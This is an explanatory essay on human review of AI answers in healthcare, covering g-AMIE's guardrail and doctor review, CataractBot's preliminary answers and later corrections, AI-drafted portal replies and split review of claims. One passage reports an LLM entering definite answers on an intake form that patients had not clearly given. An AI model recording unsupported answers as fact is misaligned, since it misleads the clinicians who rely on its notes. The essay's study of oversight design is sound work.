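### How g-AMIE withholds advice

Vedadi and colleagues built g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE") for this kind of conversation. They adapted it from AMIE, the chatbot that patients in Boston used under live supervision. g-AMIE runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

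g-AMIE starts the conversation with an intake, asking about the complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses and personal circumstances. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the case, which guides the next question. It moves on once it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a maximum number of turns.

It then asks questions to test the diagnoses on that list. If a patient with stomach pain might have gallstones or an ulcer, for example, a question about fatty meals could help tell them apart. The list changes as answers come in, but the patient doesn't see it.

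At the end of the conversation, g-AMIE summarises what the patient said and asks whether the summary is correct. It invites any remaining questions and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript. A working service would also have to tell the patient when the doctor will reply.

Patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them. Before the patient sees a reply, a second AI component, the guardrail agent, therefore checks it for a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient and revises it if it finds one. Each revision makes the patient wait longer, so the system allows at most three per turn. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

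After the chat, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a common format for medical records. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan (the next steps). The system writes the parts in that order so that it summarises the facts before drawing conclusions. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient with the proposed diagnosis and plan.

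A doctor reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which ten outpatient doctors helped design. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

The transcript matters because an AI-written note can be more definite than the conversation behind it. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians and an LLM interviewed simulated patients and filled in an evaluation form. The clinicians left half the fields unclear or unaddressed, substantially more than the LLM did. The paper attributes the difference to the LLM more readily entering a definite answer when the patient had not clearly given one. A reviewer who reads only the note would have trouble spotting such answers.

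### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 written scenarios. Half of the conditions were ones that physician assistants are expected to diagnose or manage on their own under British guidance. Physician assistants, like nurse practitioners, see patients but often work under a doctor's supervision.

Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career physician. The 10 nurse practitioners, 10 physician assistants and 20 early-career physicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and write the same kind of note and message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had done the interview. Independent physicians then rated the results.

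| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

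The 90 percent figure for abstaining from advice depends on what counts as advice. One borderline remark from g-AMIE was that it would help to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. One person rated each conversation, and when three raters had labelled earlier AI dialogues for individual advice, they agreed only 80 percent of the time. According to the ratings, g-AMIE definitely gave advice in none of its conversations, compared with 5 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15 percent for the early-career physicians. Physicians normally explain their thinking as they go, so the rule against giving advice may have felt unnatural to them.

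Messages that reviewers approved had not necessarily been checked well, at least in the opinion of other doctors. Reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios, but they often edited it first, and in 45 percent of the scenarios they saw a clinically significant reason to do so. Independent raters, who were also doctors, judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3 percent, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in 6.7 percent there wasn't enough information.

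The edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 scenarios, made no difference in 43 and reduced it in 13 (21.7 percent). Some of the decline may be regression to the mean, since good diagnoses have more room to get worse. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they sometimes shortened text or adapted it for billing, which the raters had no reason to reward. Edits tended to improve follow-up recommendations but worsen the choice of tests, where g-AMIE had done well on its own.

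The reviewers did fix some errors that could have mattered. In one case, g-AMIE left a patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. False or missing details appeared about as often in the human groups' notes. In a sample that Vedadi and colleagues examined, reviewers consistently corrected these errors, but this doesn't show whether hurried reviewers would do the same.

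### What the review costs in time

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60 percent of the time physicians spent on a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' cases, probably because g-AMIE writes longer notes. The seven reviewers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding.

Suppose a full consultation takes 20 minutes, so that a review takes 12. At 20 patients an hour, the reviews would keep four doctors busy without a break, so the service would need at least five. Watching every chat live would keep nearly seven busy. Reviews can also wait, so the service could employ enough doctors for an average hour and leave the excess from the evening rush until the next morning.

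Vedadi and colleagues write that their approach removes the bottleneck of clinician availability. It does remove the need for a doctor to be free while the patient is chatting, but a doctor still has to spend 12 minutes on the review, and the patient has to wait for it. The trial measured how long the reviews took but not how long patients would have waited for one to begin.

The 12-minute g-AMIE review covers a whole case, including a diagnosis and a plan, so it takes far longer than the 20 seconds or so that a Bangalore doctor might spend confirming a routine point. Approval before release makes the most sense for cases where the advice justifies a review of that length.

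### Why the trial does not show that patients would be safe

The actors weren't ill, so nobody's condition could get worse while a doctor was busy, and no later examination could prove a diagnosis wrong. Each scenario had a known answer. A real patient may forget a symptom, exaggerate it or answer a different question from the one on the screen. None of the 60 conversations contained definite advice, but with so few conversations, the true rate could still be about 5 percent.

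The comparison with clinicians is also weaker than it appears in the table. The clinicians had no specific training in the workflow, which was unfamiliar to them and which Google had designed for an AI system, and they couldn't examine anyone. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how well clinicians work in practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed the authors.

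Urgent cases are the most worrying. Reviewers often had to add a recommendation for more urgent care, both for g-AMIE and for the human groups. In one example, the note did not mention that the patient might need hospital treatment. A real patient would have gone without that advice until the review was finished. Reviewers asked for options beyond sending a message or requesting a follow-up, including calling the patient directly and summoning an ambulance.

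A trial with real patients would have to record how long each one waited, what they did in the meantime and how their health was weeks later. Such a trial should be feasible, because K Health, a virtual clinic, already uses a chatbot for the first interview and requires a physician's review before any prescription. The sequence of questions, summary and approval could work similarly for legal or tax advice, but the g-AMIE trial provides no timings for those fields.

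### Draft replies in doctors' inboxes

Hospitals have used a simpler form of approval before release for several years. Patients write to their doctor through an online portal and don't expect an answer within seconds. An LLM drafts a reply, and the doctor either edits and sends it or writes a new one. Because there is no chat to keep going, these systems show fairly clearly how a draft affects the reviewer's working time.

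In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a large Dutch hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. They chose the draft 58 percent of the time, but then usually discarded nearly all of its wording.

| How the clinician replied | Before starting to write | Writing | Total |
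|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From a draft, keeping less than a tenth of it | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From a draft, keeping a tenth or more | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

The times are medians, so the columns don't add up exactly. A useful draft saved 14 seconds of writing, but clinicians took 19 seconds longer to start writing. The 4-second difference in the total could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who kept the draft sent longer replies, with a median of 54 words instead of 34, so they may have given patients more for the same effort. They also chose when to use a draft, and may have used drafts for messages that were easier to answer.

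The edits could change the advice itself. For one patient who had caught a stomach virus, the draft recommended waiting three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks after the infection and mentioned possible further tests.

An earlier study at UC San Diego Health, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, found a similar pattern among 122 physicians. With drafts available, they spent more time reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts from 2023 to 2025. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts, almost always edited them, and saved time inconsistently, although many felt less burdened.

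Patients' waits got a little shorter in New York. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals over ten months. They used the AI drafts 19.4 percent of the time, and turnaround was 6.76 percent faster with drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* puts the total at more than 55,000 patient messages. The system drafted a reply to each one, but 80 percent of the messages never received any response.

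Those unused drafts can take up time too. The New York researchers estimate that reading the patient's message and the draft takes 135 percent longer than reading the message alone, according to TechTarget. If the message takes 20 seconds, the two together take 47. A service could avoid much of this by first predicting whether a message needs a reply.

Dartmouth researchers were more critical of the drafts in a newer study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), which compared AI drafts with clinicians' real replies. The data came from 146,000 messages between patients and their primary care doctors, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. The drafts often contained errors and unnecessary detail, and the researchers concluded that editing them could take longer than writing from scratch.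 But they didn't time any doctors editing drafts, and left that to future work, according to Patient Care Online (2026).

Better models may reduce the editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They thought drafts from two systems run by the hospital would need less editing than those from Epic, the hospital's records software supplier. This was also an impression, and some of the recommendations still worried the clinicians, so the paper calls for human review before sending. There may be more time to save in radiation oncology than in the Dutch hospital. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) cites averages of 3.6 minutes for clinicians and 6.4 minutes for nurses to write a reply.

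Even a perfect draft would do little to shorten the availability delay. Suppose a patient writes at nine in the morning and the doctor opens the inbox at six in the evening. If the draft saved all 157 seconds of the doctor's work, the patient would still wait nine hours and get the answer less than three minutes sooner. A doctor with twenty messages, though, would save up to 52 minutes and might get to the last patient that evening instead of the next day.

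g-AMIE's intake could help with another weakness of the drafts. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* examined 139 drafts for general questions and found that 37 percent had shortcomings in information gathering, such as missing follow-up questions. A portal draft is based on one message and parts of the patient's record. If a chatbot asked follow-up questions while the patient was still at the keyboard, the doctor might not have to send a message to get details such as when a pain started.

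### Will the user wait?

The main objection to withholding advice is that users may not wait for it. Someone who has answered ten questions and received no diagnosis can turn to another chatbot or a search engine for an immediate answer that no doctor has checked. Brodeur and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots without human oversight or a connection to the health system may underestimate how urgently a person needs care.

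A made-up example shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose that 1 percent of a clinic chatbot's unchecked answers would cause harm, and that a doctor's approval reduces this to 0.2 percent. For 1,000 users, releasing the answers unchecked would harm 10 people, and withholding them would harm 2 if everyone waited. If the users who left turned to a source whose answers cause harm 3 percent of the time, withholding would do more harm than releasing once more than about 29 percent of users left. If that source's rate were only 1 percent, the same as the chatbot's, withholding would not do more harm even if everyone left.

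So the objection holds only if enough people leave for a worse source. Another general-purpose chatbot may be about as accurate as the clinic's, or less accurate because it has no access to the patient's record. None of the studies above measured how many people leave. The actors in the g-AMIE trial rated the chatbot above the human clinicians for empathy and putting them at ease, although it gave them no diagnosis. This suggests that a chatbot can withhold advice without seeming cold, but the actors knew not to expect a diagnosis and had no illness to worry about.

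The example leaves out another advantage of withholding, which is that an answer the user never saw can't mislead them and needs no correction. Users who look elsewhere while they wait still get the doctor's message later, and it may correct what they have read. The doctor could make this more likely by asking what they have already tried.

The example also leaves out harm from the wait itself, where the objection is strongest. A patient with chest pain who waits for approval may be worse off than one who gives up and searches the web. Under Anthropic's rule, interpreting an individual's symptoms to judge how urgently they need care (triage) is itself advice that requires review, but general information and fixed rules that involve no judgement by the model are exempt. A service could therefore show the emergency number whenever a patient mentions chest pain, and leave everything else to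 the doctor.

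## Giving a preliminary answer and correcting it later

A service can show a preliminary answer immediately and send the expert's verdict later. Users can use the answer right away, but if it is wrong, a correction fully protects them only if it arrives before they act on it.

Staff at the Bangalore eye hospital preferred to risk sending patients an answer that might need correcting rather than make them wait for a verified one. Before building CataractBot, Ramjee and colleagues interviewed four eye doctors and two patient coordinators. Patients who couldn't reach a doctor phoned repeatedly, or asked friends and searched online, where they could pick up wrong information. The staff feared that patients would do the same if the chatbot withheld its answers for hours.

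The trial supports them only in part. When the bot had no answer, people turned to Google, friends and family. But participants with urgent questions also googled the immediate answers they had received, because the doctor took too long to check them. Those answers still gave them the hospital's version to compare with whatever they found.

Ramjee and colleagues considered the design compatible with OpenAI's policy at the time, which they quote as requiring a professional to review tailored medical advice. The bot couldn't see patients' records, so its preliminary answers were arguably general rather than tailored. That argument is weaker when someone asks about their own prescription.

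### How CataractBot corrects an answer

In *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, a Microsoft talk, Ho and Jain demonstrate the system with a patient asking when they can wash their hair after cataract surgery. The bot replies that they can after three days. It finds the three passages in the hospital's documents that best match the question, and the model writes the answer from those alone. If the passages don't contain the answer, the bot replies that it doesn't know.

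The answer arrives with the usual question mark. The operating doctor's copy also includes basic patient details and the names of the documents used. Under the question "Is the answer accurate and complete?", the doctor can tap "Yes", "No" or "Send to Patient Coordinator". If the doctor taps "Yes", the patient gets a green tick and a notification linked to the original answer, so a patient who has asked several questions can tell which answer the doctor has checked. In the trial, people easily missed the tick without this notification.

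In the demonstration, the doctor taps "No". The question mark becomes a red cross, and the bot asks the patient to wait for a corrected answer. The doctor can type something as short as "2 wks", which the model combines with the original answer. The patient then receives a new message with a green tick, advising them not to wash their hair for two weeks.

The doctor never sees this final message, because Ramjee and colleagues wanted to spare doctors a second check. Some experts in the trial were unsure whether the bot had understood their corrections. A correction such as "2 wks" is clear if the original answer mentions only one period. If the answer also says to avoid swimming for a week, the model might change the wrong period, and the patient would still see a green tick beside the answer.

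Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 randomly chosen corrections from the 24-week deployment and found that the model had incorporated all of them properly. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could still be about 5 percent, or 15 of the 301 corrections that experts sent. A simple safeguard would be to show the doctor the merged message with a button to stop it. A doctor who has just typed a correction still has the phone in hand, so reading two more sentences would take a few seconds and add no further wait for the doctor to become available.

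The senior surgeon who chose corrections for reuse saw the merged answers in the evening, after the patients had received them. In the trial, the surgeon edited about half of the ones worth keeping, mostly for tone and structure.

Even a sound correction may leave the patient's question unanswered. About 9 percent of the corrections in the deployment asked the patient for more information, such as a hospital identification number. The bot couldn't handle these exchanges, so patients who sent the number got "I don't know" again. In the trial, an attendant asked whether an operation could wait until February, and the doctor's correction was "Please come and check". The patient had already had a complete eye examination, and another visit would have taken two or three hours.

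### What happened to the answers

Users sent 1,992 messages during the deployment, and 1,797 of them were medical or logistical questions. Five doctors and two coordinators checked the answers. The counts below are calculated from the totals and percentages that Sachdeva and colleagues report.

| Final state of the answer | What the user saw | Medical | Logistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Green tick | 1,065 | 282 |
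| Corrected | Red cross, then a new answer with a green tick | 187 | 114 |
| Rejected, still awaiting correction | Red cross | 8 | 10 |
| Never reviewed | Question mark | 8 | 123 |
| Total | | 1,268 | 529 |

The 131 answers that nobody reviewed kept their question mark, so a user couldn't tell whether a doctor would confirm an answer in ten minutes or nobody would ever look at it. These 131 answers and the 18 rejected answers that never received a correction make up the 1.26 percent of medical and 25.14 percent of logistical answers without a complete verdict.

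Unreviewed answers also affect the approval rates. Sachdeva and colleagues report that experts approved 84.52 percent of the medical answers and 69.46 percent of the logistical ones, but these percentages leave out answers that nobody reviewed. As a share of all questions, the rates in the deployment were 84.0 and 53.3 percent. The earlier trial with 49 patients and attendants also counted approvals as a share of all questions, and its rates were 69.8 and 58.6 percent. Between the trial and the deployment, the share of answers with a green tick therefore rose for medical questions but fell for logistical ones.

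Of the 319 answers that experts rejected, about 145 were "I don't know" replies, which gave the user nothing to act on. The other 174 or so, about one in ten of all answers, needed correcting after the user had read them, usually because they were incomplete. These rates describe a GPT-4 system from 2023 and 2024. A newer model might do better, but the coordinators would still be just as busy on the day before surgery.

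### When the first reviewer doesn't respond

Escalation did little for questions that needed an answer by the next morning. If a patient asks at 5 p.m. when to come in for surgery the following day and the coordinator doesn't respond, a second coordinator receives the question at 8 p.m. Both coordinators get a reminder at 11 p.m. The question appears on an overdue list at 8 a.m., when the patient may already be at the hospital.

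Leaving such a question unanswered can create more work. One attendant who asked when to come in got no useful answer, then tapped nine of the bot's suggested questions, including one about the inpatient department's phone number. Each of those replies also had to be checked.

The bot's prompts may have made the timing worse. At 4 p.m. on the day before surgery, and on four other days around it, the bot reminded people that they could ask questions. People sent more questions between 3 and 6 p.m. than at midday or in the evening, and Sachdeva and colleagues think the reminders were probably the reason. But in the earlier trial, experts gave the most replies between 4 and 5 p.m., so a question sent at 5:30 came just after their most active hour. A prompt at 11 a.m. would give people time to ask before the lunch break and the end of the working day.

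Escalation also changes who checks the answer. In the trial, the second expert verified 37.5 percent of the answers. The operating doctors had met their patients, but the doctor who took over often hadn't met the patient and could then give only general advice.

Doctors could also pass a question to a coordinator. The question then showed a green tick on the doctors' phones because their part was finished, although the patient was still waiting for a coordinator. Experts in the deployment redirected questions between doctors and coordinators 112 times.

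ASHABot, a related chatbot for community health workers in India, instead asks more people when it has no answer. According to *DILBot*, Jain's slides on these systems, the bot asks ten nurse-midwives, then ten more after an hour and another ten after two hours, until it has three relevant replies. It stops at the fourth hour, which limits the wait.

A larger group helps less if several members have to reply. Suppose each reviewer has a 15 percent chance of responding within an hour, independently of the others. The chance of at least one reply is 28 percent with two reviewers and 80 percent with ten. But the chance of at least three replies from ten reviewers is only 18 percent.

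### CataractBot after the published studies

The hospital group has since extended CataractBot to Hyderabad and Jaipur. According to Jain's slides, more than 1,800 patients and attendants at the three hospitals have used it, with more than 7,500 questions and over 90 percent "Yes" answers. Ho and Jain report more than 3,000 patients and 10,000 questions over 9 to 12 months, with over 20 doctors verifying answers. If these doctors had shared the questions equally, each would have had fewer than two a day.

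Ho and Jain also report that over 11,000 community health workers have used the version made for them, and that a third chatbot, OncoBot, serves patients having surgery for head and neck cancer. Jain's slides list OncoBot as an example of the same design, which gives an instant answer before an expert checks it. Ramjee and colleagues had suggested that for high-risk uses such as cancer treatment, it might be better to withhold answers until an expert had verified them. They also proposed comparing the two approaches directly.

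The growth suggests hospitals find the system worth running, but neither the talk nor the slides give the time the verdicts took or the number of answers that went unreviewed. If the 90 percent figure covers only reviewed answers, it has the same weakness as the earlier approval rates.

### When the user has already acted

If the patient in the demonstration asked about hair washing on the third day after surgery and the bot replied that three days is enough, the patient could shower before the doctor checked the answer. The doctor's correction, "2 wks", would arrive two and a half hours later and could prevent only later washes. The attendant who asked about eye drops similarly had to rely on an unchecked answer or risk giving the next drop late.

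Let a be the share of users with a wrong answer who act before the correction arrives, and m the share of the rest who never see it. The correction then reaches this share of them in time:

protected share = (1 − a)(1 − m)

If 40 percent of people act before the correction arrives and 10 percent of the others miss it, the correction protects 54 percent. Faster reviews would reduce the share who act early, but they wouldn't help people who had muted the chat. The hospital studies measured neither the share who acted early nor the share who missed a correction. Their evidence on what people did before the verdict comes from interviews, and only 10 of the 31 patient-attendant pairs in the trial were interviewed a week after surgery.

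A wrong answer can also do harm without anyone acting on it. CataractBot told one attendant that coughing on the day of surgery was dangerous because it raises the pressure in the eye. The doctor later said coughing was completely fine, but the answer had already frightened the attendant.

How much a late correction helps depends more on what the reader has already done than on the profession involved. For example, a chatbot might wrongly tell a tenant to withhold the last month's rent, and a lawyer might correct the answer the next morning. The correction is enough if the tenant has only drafted a letter to the landlord, but if the rent is already overdue, the tenant may have a new legal problem.

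### When the correction doesn't fully work

Retracted information can continue to affect people's judgements, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes the standard experiment, in which some participants read a text containing a false claim and later read a correction, while a control group reads a version without the claim. The corrected group usually ends up less accurate than the control group. This comparison resembles the choice between correcting a preliminary answer and withholding it until an expert has approved it.

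In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) gave 435 people a fictional news report about the shutdown of a waterworks. The report first blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then retracted the accusation. The claim and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned who the source was just before reading each statement, and others only afterwards.

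When people knew the source beforehand, journalists' claims influenced their judgements more than bloggers' claims did, and journalists' retractions were more effective. When they learned the source afterwards, its credibility made no difference. Hey and colleagues' explanation is that readers build a mental picture of an event as they read, and don't completely revise it after a retraction. The main rival theory is that people remember both statements but sometimes fail to recall the retraction when they make a judgement. The results fit the first theory better, though it couldn't explain all of them.

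This is a reason to put the words "Not yet checked by a doctor" before an answer. CataractBot added its question mark as a WhatsApp reaction, a small symbol at the edge of the message, which someone might notice only after reading the advice. The position may matter less to people who already know that every first answer is unverified, as CataractBot's users would if they remembered their introduction to it. The experiment was also about news, and participants did not have to make decisions about their own eye care.

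Corrections work to a large extent. Research summarised in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) indicates that they usually reduce the influence of misinformation without removing it, and rarely strengthen the false belief. The effect isn't equally reliable everywhere. *Did he or didn't he?* found mixed evidence for it in three experiments on impressions of a man called John, where researchers retracted a damaging claim about him, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife.

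A retraction works better if it replaces the false explanation with another one. CataractBot's red cross showed users only that the answer was wrong. Most users got a replacement answer within minutes, but 18 were left with just the red cross. Correcting an instruction from "three days" to "two weeks" is fairly easy, but a wrong explanation may be harder to dislodge. If the bot attributes a red eye to shampoo and the doctor suspects an infection, the patient needs to hear about the infection, or may go on believing that shampoo is the cause.

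### What corrections do to trust

Corrections can also change how much people trust the chatbot. In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false health claim, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the same session, participants received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page.

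All three corrections reduced belief in the claim by about the same amount, but the experiment had 40 people per group and could have missed small differences. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after Dr. Kerry's correction and 4.76 after the web page's. Sen and Lee conclude that social chatbots should correct their own mistakes.

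That advice suits a company that wants people to keep trusting its chatbot, but a hospital has reason to want patients to trust unchecked answers less than checked ones. Four participants in the CataractBot trial said they trusted its unverified answers less after a doctor had corrected one. This was sensible, since experts had marked 29.4 percent of the answers as incorrect. One attendant described being "in the question mark zone" until the tick appeared.

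People may not develop this caution unless they see the results of the checks. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants adjusted their reliance on an adviser only if they received explicit feedback on which answers were correct. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Showing a tick or a cross for every check therefore also helps users judge the next preliminary answer.

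### Staff who read every reply after sending

A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, corrected mistakes in a more personal way. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave access to the bot to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and put another 104 on a waiting list. Users could start a conversation whenever they needed to talk, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

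Therabot replied immediately. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* explains that trained staff reviewed every message after Therabot sent it and contacted the participant if it was inappropriate. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct the bot. CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from a Dartmouth research centre, gives suicidal thoughts as an example of a safety concern and medical advice as an example of an inappropriate reply. So the staff had to check users' messages for signs of danger as well as correct Therabot's mistakes.

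Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. This counts only the errors they noticed and acted on, so the true error rate may be higher. Spread evenly over the four weeks, that would be almost 1,000 replies a day. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take more than five hours a day, which is feasible in a trial but expensive for a service with thousands of users.

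The summaries from CTBH and National Elf Service do not say how soon staff read the messages, which matters if someone writes about suicide at two in the morning. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot that used automated alerts to find urgent cases. The software flagged 8 percent of participants, and reviewers checked every alert within two hours. None met the criteria for contacting the person. Reviewers read far less with this approach, but they depend on the software to detect danger.

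### What the user should see

The label on a preliminary answer should tell the user that nobody has checked it yet, when a reviewer will probably reply, and what to avoid doing until then. For the hair-washing question, it might read: "Not yet checked by a doctor. Your doctor usually replies between 4 and 5 p.m. Please don't wash your hair until then." Users would see this label before the answer.

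The service has to base the expected time on its own records. A forecast based on the time of day would probably be more accurate than a fixed promise. If the expected time passes without a verdict, the label should change. After a fixed limit, it should state that no one has checked the answer and whom the user can call.

Experts can write instructions in advance for what to do until the answer is checked, one for each common topic, so a doctor doesn't have to be free whenever someone asks. Delaying a hair wash for a few hours does almost no harm, but delaying an eye drop may. If neither acting nor waiting is safe, the message should give the phone number of someone who can answer immediately, rather than a preliminary answer to be checked hours later.

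A correction should state what has changed and what to do if the user has already followed the earlier advice. The final message in Ho and Jain's demonstration gives the new advice but does not mention the earlier advice to wait three days. A clearer message would read: "Correction from your doctor: wait two weeks before washing your hair. The earlier message said three days, which is too short. If you have already washed it, call this number." The doctor can add a reason if there is one, and should see the whole message before the patient does.

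The service also needs to know whether the correction has reached the user. It could ask the user to tap a button and have staff phone anyone who doesn't. At the Bangalore hospital, experts sent 301 corrections in 24 weeks, or fewer than two a day, and many of those only supplied an answer where the AI had said "I don't know". Calling the few people who had received risky advice and hadn't opened the correction would take little time, though staff would also have to make these calls on the day before surgery.

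## Dividing one check into smaller tasks

A correction does more good the sooner it arrives, and several reviewers may be able to finish a check faster than one. In split review, a service divides the check of one answer into smaller tasks for different people or different times. Suppose a patient at the eye hospital asks, "Can I take my blood pressure tablet on the morning of the operation, and when do I have to be there?" The service could split the check in four ways:

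- by subject: a doctor checks the advice about the tablet, and a patient coordinator checks the arrival time
- by claim: each reviewer checks one factual statement
- by stage: one reviewer marks anything that looks wrong, a second corrects it, and a third confirms the correction
- by urgency: a reviewer checks at once whether the answer could do serious harm, and a doctor checks the rest later

### A doctor for one half, a coordinator for the other

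CataractBot sorts questions by subject, but it sends each one whole to either a doctor or a coordinator. This suits nearly all of its users, since Sachdeva and colleagues found several questions in only 1.17 percent of messages.

The experts redirected 112 of the questions the bot had sorted, about 99 of them from a doctor to a coordinator. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 of the redirected questions and thought the bot had sorted all of them correctly. The doctors were handing over easy medical questions, such as what light meal to eat before surgery.

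When a patient asks about both the tablet and the arrival time, a doctor has to check one half of the answer and a coordinator the other. In the deployment, doctors took 159 minutes on average to verify an answer and coordinators took 164. If the two waits are independent and roughly exponentially distributed, the patient waits about four hours on average for both checks. The service can let the patient use part of the answer sooner by showing a separate tick for each half as soon as its reviewer has finished. That works only if the halves don't depend on each other. If the advice about the tablet depends on the time of the operation, for example, the doctor needs the coordinator's answer first.

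### Six claims at the same time

Suppose an answer contains six claims, and one reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, or 3 minutes in total. Six reviewers who took one claim each would finish in 30 seconds if every claim took exactly that long. But some claims take longer than others, and the verdict has to wait for the slowest reviewer. If the times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 seconds, the last reviewer finishes on average after

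30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 73.5 seconds

With six reviewers working, the first finishes after an average of 5 seconds (30 divided by 6). The second finishes an average of 6 seconds later, and the gaps keep growing. After the fifth finishes, the others wait another 30 seconds on average for the last one.

Each reviewer also has to read the question and the rest of the answer to understand the claim. If this takes 15 seconds and combining the results takes another 20, the patient waits about 109 seconds. That is 71 seconds less than with a single reviewer, but the total work rises from 180 to 290 seconds. The table shows what happens with other numbers of reviewers, assuming they divide the 3 minutes equally and each share varies in the same way.

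| Reviewers | Average time to a verdict | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 s | 180 s |
| 2 | 170 s | 230 s |
| 3 | 145 s | 245 s |
| 6 | 109 s | 290 s |
| 12 | 82 s | 380 s |

Using two reviewers saves the patient only 10 seconds and adds 50 seconds of work. The wait can't fall below the 35 seconds needed for reading and combining, however many reviewers the service adds.

The extra work also affects everyone else in the queue. At 20 questions an hour, the six-way split would increase the reviewers' total work from 60 minutes an hour to nearly 97.

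The example assumes that all six reviewers can start at once. If six doctors at the Bangalore hospital each took 160 minutes on average to become free, with the same kind of variation, the last would start after about six and a half hours. Splitting the check would then save 71 seconds of checking but add almost four hours of waiting for doctors to become free.

Splitting works better for the tenant's question about the deposit, because a minute of background reading is short compared with the 6 minutes it takes to check each court decision. One lawyer would need 35 minutes, including 6 for each of the five decisions. Suppose instead that five lawyers each spend a minute on the tenant's question and then check one decision. If their times vary as in the medical example, the last lawyer finishes after just under 15 minutes. One of them then takes 5 minutes to read the whole answer and correct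 it, so the tenant waits about 20 minutes. The lawyers do only 5 minutes of extra work in total.

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reviews 107 papers on dividing a task among crowd workers or several LLM calls, and describes a similar trade-off. Many of these workflows finished sooner than one person could, because parts of the work ran in parallel, but they often cost more than simpler methods. Early mistakes could also spread to later steps, and the finished pieces didn't always fit together.

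### Cutting an answer into claims

Reviewers can divide the claims only after someone separates them, which an LLM can do in seconds. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) defines an atomic claim as a single statement that someone can verify without the rest of the answer. In the procedure it describes, a model splits each sentence, replaces pronouns with names, restores any missing information about time, cause or comparison, and adds necessary background. It then checks that the result is concrete enough to verify.

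A chatbot might say, "After that, you can wash it, but keep your eyes closed." A reviewer who saw only this sentence couldn't check it. The model would need to turn the first part into "A patient can wash their hair two weeks after cataract surgery."

LLMs seem fairly reliable at splitting an answer into separate claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that an LLM had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original answer, and the LLM missed three claims. Another 13, almost one per answer, made sense only with the surrounding text.

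The number of claims is a bigger problem. These answers, which included biographies, averaged 27 claims each. At 30 seconds per claim, one reviewer would need almost 14 minutes to check an average answer. A service would have to group related claims or skip the trivial ones, and skipping them requires someone who can judge which claims matter.

### Doctors who judged one sentence at a time

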